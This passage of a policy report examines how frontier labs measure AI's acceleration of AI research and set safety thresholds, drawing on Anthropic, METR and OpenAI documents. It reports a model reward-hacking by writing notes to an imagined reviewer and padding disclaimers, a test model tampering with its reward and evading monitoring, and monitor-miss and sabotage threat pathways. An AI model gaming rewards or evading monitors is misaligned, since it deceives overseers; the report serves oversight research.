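| Computing's share of research spending | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments | Calculation and reporting |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Companies | Collection across teams, and regular updates |

Companies already publish many test scores, but Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development. Chan and colleagues want companies to concentrate on three neglected questions: whether AI helps safety research as much as capabilities research, how automation affects oversight, and how much of the development work AI actually does.

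Some of the neglected metrics, such as counts of sabotage attempts or missed defects, could embarrass a company, whereas high test scores help it sell models and attract staff. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive figures, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. A plan can also commit the company to a schedule of measurements before anyone has seen the results.

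The metrics work best in combination. Greater AI participation in high-stakes decisions might be harmless, but it would be alarming if defects in AI's work were rising too. Headcount is especially ambiguous. It could fall because of automation or a hiring freeze, and it could rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable as long as some essential step still needs them. Bodkin and colleagues object that such metrics lag behind events and that a company can't use them to determine how much automation is too much. The first objection applies more to defects, which people often discover months later, than to test scores, which can rise before anyone hands the work over to AI.

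### How Anthropic made its 26% figure

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. They cover AI's share of the research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did not reach "autonomous" on any of the work Anthropic measured.

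IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its model development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude rated the results on Epoch AI's scale.

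This is more systematic than asking engineers to guess, but one copy of Claude is rating another, and the two may share blind spots. The sample also leaves out anything that nobody wrote down, such as a decision made over lunch. The figure depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between "collaborates" and "leads". If many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest improvement in the model, or a slightly more generous reading of "leads", could account for much of the jump. A developer that copies the method should have people rate a few hundred tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, publish how often their ratings match Claude's, and keep the same rater and instructions from one period to the next.

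Anthropic's oversight figures are harder to interpret. In August the company's real-time monitor, which checks agents' actions before they take effect, covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in the month. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 reach a person.

A low rate of blocking could mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor rarely notices when they do. Planting sabotage attempts and counting how many the monitor catches can help distinguish the two. Suppose the monitor catches half of the planted attempts, real ones are equally hard to spot, and every block was justified. Then the monitor missed about as many dangerous actions as it blocked. Even a perfect catch rate would not show whether staff understand the research. Bodkin and colleagues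 point out that no figure from Anthropic or OpenAI shows this either.

### From productivity to progress

Staff surveys are easy to run, but the answers can be badly wrong. In an early-2025 trial by METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, even though they believed it made them faster. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about today's tools, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

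METR (2026) drew on that research when it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, one of the company's periodic assessments of catastrophic risk from its models. METR concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic framed them, among other things.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment, but growth in code is hard to interpret. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportion. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could only double the number of projects they complete, and so the amount of useful code. If a company's code grows much more than that, either coding can partly replace the other work, for instance by letting researchers try ten ideas instead of choosing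 one carefully, or much of the extra code is of little use. Thomas Kwa of METR used a similar argument to infer how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, and noted that colleagues disagreed with it.

Nobody has settled how to convert productivity into progress either. Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, which implies about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up researchers' labour fivefold would be enough. Because these figures differ by a factor of eight, two people can read the same survey and disagree about whether progress has doubled.

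### Measuring progress directly

A company can avoid the conversion by measuring how fast its models improve. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

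The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

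METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and they guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

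Progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI's contribution. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. METR's baseline begins at about the same time, so the recent doubling probably comes on top of an earlier one. A plan should fix its baseline in advance. If the pace of progress doubled every year and the company always compared it with the previous year's, the company would report "twice as fast" each year, even though the pace after three years would be eight times the original.

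The plan should also require the company to publish a range for its estimate of the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public Risk Report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to a doubling.

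### Perplexity as a yardstick

Benchmarks wear out, because once models answer almost everything correctly, a better model can't score much higher. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, lasts longer. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over *N* tokens is

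*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

and its perplexity is e^*L*. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1.

A developer can compute both figures for every base model it trains, using private text that the model cannot have seen. The text has to stay the same from year to year, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others.

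Standard scaling laws suggest that if the computing power used in training grows at a steady percentage each year, loss should fall by less each year. A common form is *L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^α, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, *E* is the unpredictability that no model can remove, and *A* and α are constants. If a developer's loss starts to fall faster, either its computing power is growing much faster than before or something else has improved, such as the algorithms or the data. The loss curve can't be used to tell which of these happened, or whether AI discovered the improvement, and Chan and colleagues see a similar weakness in measures of computing efficiency. A fall twice as fast also wouldn't mean that research ability was growing twice as fast, since no established formula converts one into the other.

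Perplexity also measures only the base model. If a lab kept the same base model and used its chips for post-training, the model could become a much better agent, but the lab's perplexity record would show no progress.

This gap would matter most if a plan used perplexity as a limit, because a company could stay within the limit while its models kept improving. A plan can use perplexity to track pre-training, as long as the company also tests the finished model.

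### Does the loop feed itself?

A company could have all these figures and still not know whether each improvement leads to further ones. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a recursive reproduction number for this, which resembles the number that epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow:

*R* = χ*a* / σ

The recursive gain, *a*, is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into a successor. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes harder as capability rises. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when *R* is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

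Suppose a 1% improvement in AI's research ability would make later research 0.8% more productive, but only half of that gain is realized, and the same improvement makes further progress 0.5% harder. Then *R* = 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, and successive improvements get smaller. If the company streamlines its reviews so that three quarters of the gain is realized, *R* rises to 1.2 with the same model, and people may still be involved throughout.

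In the basic model, more chips or staff speed up progress without changing *R*, so fast progress does not prove that the loop feeds itself. A loop that feeds itself may also start too slowly for anyone to notice. Its speed depends on the delay τ before an improvement returns in a successor, and its growth rate can't exceed ln(*R*)/τ. With *R* at 1.2, that limit is a factor of 1.44 a year for a six-month cycle and about 2.07 for a three-month cycle. Growth can also end if progress becomes hard enough to bring *R* back below 1.

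Labs also learn from one another through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If two similar labs each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work and another 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined *R* is 1.1. The industry then has a self-feeding loop even though neither lab has one alone, and neither could discover this from its own records.

Estimating *R* would require data that no lab has published. A lab would first have to measure research ability by how much the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks falls, holding prices and quality constant. To estimate *a*, it could give the new model to randomly chosen teams, leave the others with the old one, and compare their research. To estimate χ, it would have to trace which improvements made by AI reach a tested successor. The hardest term to estimate is σ, because the lab has to know how much harder the next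 advance is when the amount of help from AI stays the same. It might keep one team on an old model for several cycles, though few managers would want to do this.

Small errors matter when *R* is near 1. If the numerator and denominator could each be off by 30%, the true value behind an estimate of 1.0 could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.86. For now, the formula is more useful as a list of what to record than as a basis for decisions.

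### Where agents still fail

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work. Despite faster AI progress, none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two that top its capabilities index.

METR found a related weakness in 2025, when it ran an agent on a few of the software tasks from its trial with developers. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a person's review. A benchmark that used only the automatic tests would have counted much of that code as successful.

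Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, and the agent in METR's test is long out of date. The failures are also compatible with METR's finding of a doubled pace, because a researcher who chooses the idea and delegates the rest can work much faster even if the agents would fail alone. METR also found that AI working by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. The slow tenth in the example at the start may be mostly choosing ideas and noticing that a result is wrong.

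A developer can test its models on that kind of work directly, using discoveries it never published. It can keep a few of them out of its training data and away from its agents, since each discovery is useful as a test only until a model has seen it. It can then ask each new model to find them again and record what share of the human researchers' improvement the model achieves. A steady rise in that share would show that AI was learning to do the part of research that still limits AI self-improvement, before the developer had used that ability to build a successor.

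## Setting thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

A developer could watch that share rise for a year without changing how it works, so the plan also has to name a capability threshold, the value at which stronger safeguards become due. It has to specify in advance what quantity counts, what baseline the company compares it with, who measures it, when the result is due, and what happens if the result is uncertain.

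The quantity a threshold measures matters because researchers' productivity can double long before the pace of progress does. The baseline is just as easy to get wrong. When METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, it used a baseline that ended in October 2025. AP (2026) reported the result as twice the pace of a year ago, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, described it as twice the pace of the preceding twelve months. According to METR, the faster trend had already begun a year before the report, so the AP's wording, taken literally, would mean the pace had since doubled again, which METR did not find.

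Whoever takes the measurements needs access to the company's unreleased models, because those are the ones doing the research. Without a deadline, the company can keep assessing the data for as long as it likes.

The rule for handling uncertain estimates can affect when safeguards trigger more than the choice of threshold does. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold is 2 and the interval keeps these proportions as the estimate rises, a rule to act as soon as the interval includes 2 would trigger safeguards at a central estimate of about 1.4, while a rule to wait until the whole interval is above 2 would trigger them at about 2.5.

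### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, took effect on July 8. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, where its models are probably strongest and where rapid progress could soon lead to the other dangers.

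The company considers the threshold met if either of two tests is satisfied:

- *Replacement:* its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- *Acceleration:* it observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

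A footnote defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the scaleup in one year is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient in that year, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

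Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, estimates how much extra research labour it takes to triple the rate at which better algorithms are discovered. In a simple model, labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to discovery. If only labour increases, the rate grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's estimate, though METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

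Two thresholds that both involve a doubling can trigger safeguards at very different points, depending on what is doubled. Clymer and colleagues' first threshold is reached when AI roughly doubles a lab's productivity. By Cotra's estimate, Anthropic's is reached when AI has multiplied researchers' labour about tenfold, which lets a company automate far more of its research before stronger safeguards are triggered.

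### How the wording changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. It completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Version 3.1, released in April, changed how the company applies the threshold to better match what it had intended, and clarified that the company may consider pausing even when its commitments don't require it.

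Version 3.4 settled a harder case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. If good ideas were running out, progress without AI might fall to half its old pace, and AI might bring it back up. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the models would be improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this doesn't meet the threshold, because the slowdown might keep cancelling out AI's help. The company explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

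The reasoning is sound for a threshold about runaway speed. But the company in this example would depend on AI for half its progress, and a model can sabotage its successor or pass a flaw to it at any pace of progress. So the plan also needs a threshold for dependence, such as one based on the share of research that AI leads.

The new wording also took effect a week before July 15, the cut-off date for models covered by Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Nothing suggests that the company timed the change to its advantage, and the report has a section on it. Still, a company that redefines a threshold while approaching it will attract suspicion. It could avoid much of that suspicion by applying both the old and new definitions for one reporting period and publishing both results.

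### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three risks: self-improvement, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. The wording below comes from version 2, dated April 15, 2025, which critics were still addressing after the release of GPT-5.5.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet the company's High standard |
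| Critical | Fully automates AI research, shown by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator, since it would appear before progress accelerates, and the faster generations a lagging indicator, since they would appear only once progress has accelerated. Its example of a generation is the step between its reasoning models o1 and o3, which would take four weeks at the faster pace.

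The halt is firmer than anything Anthropic attaches to its threshold. The requirements at the High level are much weaker. OpenAI wants that level to prompt investment in safety research, operations and security, so that these are well advanced before a model becomes Critical. But the only safeguard it lists for self-improvement at the High level is security, which protects against theft but does little about the risks from a model already in use inside the company. For cyberattacks, the High level also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's September 2026 account of its research describes agents writing the code and monitoring training runs, which already resembles the description of the High level.

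### How much progress fits into the delay

Critics object that the Critical level takes effect too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make 2.5 years of normal progress in that time at five times the normal pace. At four weeks per generation, it would have completed six generations before the lagging indicator required a halt. This estimate assumes that the pace jumps from normal to fivefold overnight. If the pace instead climbed steadily over the preceding year, OpenAI would make another three years of normal progress during that year.

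| What happens before the threshold counts as met | Calendar time | Normal progress in that time | Progress beyond the normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pace for a year | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| Fivefold pace for three months | 0.25 years | 1.25 years | 1 year |
| Fivefold pace for six months | 0.5 years | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| A steady climb to fivefold over a year, then six months at that pace | 1.5 years | 5.5 years | 4 years |

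Safety researchers and governments would have to handle the progress in the last column on top of what they normally face. "Several months" is undefined, and if OpenAI reads it as six months instead of three, that extra progress doubles. Anthropic's test has a lower threshold, and the company can act when it expects the doubling instead of waiting a year to observe it. OpenAI's leading indicator helps little because it is met only when an agent already does research better than people.

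The critics also argue that nobody can measure the Critical level. OpenAI names no benchmark for a superhuman research scientist and no way to decide whether two generations of models represent equal progress. Even the best-studied trend is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates how long pre-training algorithms take to double in efficiency, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The critics are right that definitions are missing, but they overstate the problem of uncertain estimates. The interval around METR's estimate for Anthropic has an upper bound of 2.8, so a fivefold speed-up in the same index would probably be detectable, provided OpenAI had chosen the index beforehand.

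OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none assessed self-improvement. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge for itself that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

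### A proposed two-month limit

The critics propose that OpenAI halt when a model's time horizon passes two months, and that an independent body decide whether it has. METR defines the time horizon as the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A good researcher needs roughly two months to produce a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. The critics admit that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and care more about having a concrete commitment. Assuming the horizon doubles roughly every three and a half months, they expected about two years to prepare before a model reached the limit.

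This would replace two vague indicators with one that outsiders already publish. But the new indicator becomes hard to measure at the point where it is needed, because somebody has to do each task to find out how long it takes people. Fifty two-month tasks, each done once by one person, would take more than eight years of labour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

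The threshold's unit of time also needs defining, because two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, while two calendar months is 1,440. That difference is two doublings, which take about seven months at the critics' rate.

A time horizon also measures what a model can do alone. But so far AI has sped up Anthropic's research mainly by helping people, and a limit based on solo work could miss that speedup. The independent judge is the better part of the proposal, and a company could adopt one with any metric.

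### The test in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold had its first serious test in the autumn of 2026. The company had been reporting low risk for months, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* initially concluded that the February report did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again rated the risk low and described the model's effect on research as in line with current trends. METR's testing of that model was consistent with this assessment.

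The estimates then rose quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces them from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card, about six weeks before METR's report, to about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model and about 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. Someone looking only at public models could still have argued that there had been a single jump, not a lasting change in the trend.

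Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so the next steps appeared in documents for investors. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on October 26, and Zinner compared it with its two later amendments. In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the first amendment also disclosed that the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

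METR published its review of the August Risk Report three days later. METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. The threshold is an early warning that preparations are due, so a model can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it in July.

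On November 6 Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The disagreement is partly about dates, since METR's review looked back to July and its companion assessment ran to October. It is also about causes, which the public can't check because METR had to leave out much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder whose job as responsible scaling officer includes interpreting the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to Brinsa, McCandlish added that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

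The threshold also depends on what caused an earlier speed-up, because the policy's baseline includes the fastest extended pace reached without much help from AI. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that its faster progress in 2025 came mainly from factors other than AI. If such factors had raised the pace by 30% for long enough, the threshold would rise from 2 to 2.6 times the earlier pace, but it would stay at 2 if AI had caused the increase. People could therefore accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

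On November 9, Anthropic released a new model, which it described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Zinner, Anthropic judged in the accompanying system card that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, called that assessment uncertain, and added that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed the next day. In it, the company disclosed that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on observations of its current ones. The company also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

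Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about automated research. Zinner is more forgiving and points out that both statements can be true, because the card was about one model and the filing was about the company's overall progress. That reading fits the policy, which lets Anthropic act on expectations. But anyone who read the system card, the obvious place to look for a safety finding, would have gotten the wrong idea of how far the company had progressed.

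Acting on a forecast was the right way to use an early warning, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is finished. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment.

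### What the determination changed

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- pursue unconventional security research, aimed at stopping the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude
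- carry out systematic alignment assessments, which examine how its models behave, partly by studying their internal workings and by testing whether its auditors can be fooled
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses
- publish Risk Reports on the state of all this, with review by at least one independent outsider.

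According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached its goal for finding weaknesses on October 6, five weeks before the filing. It had built an automated system and compared it with bug bounties that ran from April to September. Those bounties covered safeguards against biological weapons, so the result provides little evidence about sabotage of a successor.

The determination did not stop any training or require a new approval. The policy sets no deadlines for these plans, and Anthropic makes its stronger demands only as recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user, thief or insider, including the chief executive, could use their models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. The company wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit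 to following them unilaterally". When Zinner checked on November 12, Anthropic's news and policy pages had no separate announcement. In the filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications and promised further reports.

The policy's firmer obligations may not apply either, because they depend on individual models. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. It must obtain an external review if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. Its promise to delay development when it has a clear lead over every competitor also applies only if it has such a model or is about to have one. A determination about the company's overall pace doesn't identify any model, so Anthropic could reasonably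 decide that its next model is highly capable, but it could also argue that none is yet.

A plan can close this gap by starting every deadline on the date of the determination, whether it concerns one model or the whole company. Currently, the next fixed date is that of the regular Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, so the next one is due by February 2027. If progress were twice as fast as normal, three months would bring six months' worth of normal progress.

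### Smaller steps, taken sooner

Anthropic's policy acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter requirements. These would also make uncertainty easier to handle, because a company can accept more false alarms when the required response is light. Keeping better logs because of a mistaken estimate wastes some storage and staff time, whereas holding back a new model could delay the company by months in a race. The table below illustrates how a plan could use this difference.

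| Step | When it begins | What becomes due |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The best estimate reaches 1.5 times a fixed baseline | Complete logs of all work on successors, and a new estimate every month |
| Prepare | Twice the baseline is plausible | Outside review of the estimate within 30 days, and a dated schedule for the remaining safeguards |
| Restrict | Twice the baseline is more likely than not, or an estimate is more than two weeks late | No new model joins the research until the safeguards are working |

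The baseline would be a named period that nobody may change later. The estimate would count unreleased models from the day most staff could use them, as METR's assessment did, so that a company could not make its progress look slower by not releasing its best models. Because of the rule about late estimates, a company would gain nothing by delaying its estimate.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to begin the "prepare" step in August, when the private version of its Risk Report called a factor above two plausible. That was about three months before it told investors it had met the threshold. A company bound by such rules would have a reason to avoid the word "plausible", so the estimate should be made by someone whose schedule doesn't depend on it.

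## Testing a new model before it joins the research

A company that keeps a new model out of its research needs a way to decide when to let it in. An evaluation gate is a point where work must stop until the model passes named tests and a named person approves. A single gate just before public release would come too late. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A plan needs gates at four earlier points, each before a step that gives the model more influence over its successors.

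The table below shows one way to set them up. At every gate, the safety reviewer keeps the power of veto.

| Gate | What the company tests | Who decides | What counts as a pass | What happens if the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Saved versions of the model, for cheating and deception; training tasks and graders, for flaws | The approver of the training run | No new kind of cheating since the last saved version, and no flagged task still in use | Training stops, then resumes from the last version that passed |
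| Before first internal use | The final version, with the tools and permissions that staff will give it | A named senior officer | Every test complete on that version, with no serious breach of its limits | A few users try it in an isolated environment for a fixed time |
| Before autonomous research | Long unattended tasks in a copy of the company's systems, with planted chances to cheat or commit sabotage | The senior officer, after an outside evaluator has checked the tests | A failure rate below a figure that the plan sets in advance | A person keeps directing each task |
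| Before work on a successor | How the model handles training data, graders and safety evidence, using tests that no related model helped to build | The senior officer, with a written outside opinion | A written argument for safety that does not depend on the model's own work | The model keeps its other uses but gets no access to the successor |

If developers have doubts about a model before its first internal use, a limited trial is reasonable, because they can only learn how it behaves in daily work by working with it. If they have doubts before it starts work on a successor, even a limited trial could do harm, since one altered grader can shape the next model. A fixed waiting period after training, such as 14 days, would keep developers from skipping tests to meet deadlines.

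How much testing a model needs also depends on how well it does research. Anthropic measures this with CoBench, a set of problems from inside the company that its staff have already solved. A model's score is the share of problems it can trace to their root cause. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff.

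Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, any internal model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" automatically falls under the 30-day rule for publishing an analysis of riskier models. The company may start the research before it publishes the analysis, so the rule requires reporting but not prior approval.

### Correcting a model during training

In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview was learning to "reward-hack", which means earning rewards without doing the task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from a version that had not yet learned to reward-hack.

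By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, for problems ranging from loopholes to broken instructions, and reinstated them only after staff had fixed them. Some flawed tasks still stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. These reviewers treated an unclear result as a pass. A plan can make this mistake less likely by requiring a second person, who did not build the task, to agree to every dismissal.

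To see how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks with known loopholes. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring to cheat. None of the company's public models tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly. The experiment concentrated flaws that a normal training run would mix with many sound tasks, but it is good evidence that repairing tasks prevents some dangerous behaviour.

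If a company retrains a model every time it fails a test, it will eventually get a model that passes, perhaps only because the model has learned to behave well on that test. The company should therefore keep some tests out of its training decisions, so that their results are still informative at the later gates.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, is an example of a written argument for safety. It defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if the computation could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. This definition includes scheming that leaves no visible trace, but not honest mistakes or sloppy code.

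The company considers three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, unknown severe misalignment across many situations, and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The total risk is

*R* = Σ *pᵢhᵢuᵢ*

For each kind, *p* is the probability that it exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. Anthropic rates these terms in words such as "low" and supports the ratings with eight claims. The last column below lists limits that Anthropic admits, objections from Mowshowitz, and other objections that follow from the argument itself.

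| Claim | Main evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert abilities | In tests, they were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at hiding their actions | A model with such abilities might also recognise the tests |
| 2. Known misalignment does little expected harm | In the cases so far, models were trying to finish a task, and none was catastrophic | Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect |
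| 3. Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Similar earlier models showed none, and a model that Anthropic trained to misbehave was easy to spot | Anthropic became less sure after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 4. Misalignment limited to particular situations does little expected harm | A weaker form of the same evidence, plus the many steps a model would have to get right | The trigger may be something tests can't reproduce, such as certainty that nobody is watching |
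| 5. Anthropic would probably stop harm from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | A model would need several attempts, and monitors would probably catch one | The warning signs may resemble misbehaviour that staff already tolerate |
| 6. It is somewhat likely to stop harm from the kind in claim 3 | Little direct evidence | Nobody can respond to something that nobody has noticed |
| 7. Eight listed pathways cover the main dangers | Anthropic's own analysis of how a catastrophe could begin | Good defences against eight expected dangers reveal little about an unexpected one |
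| 8. Deliberately planted misalignment poses a low risk | It is difficult to plant, and few people would want to cause a catastrophe | A person could plant a flaw for a minor purpose and cause far worse harm |

The pathways include undermining safety research, planting backdoors in code and poisoning the training data of future models. Others involve unmonitored copies of a model running inside or outside the company, and interference with rival developers and governments.

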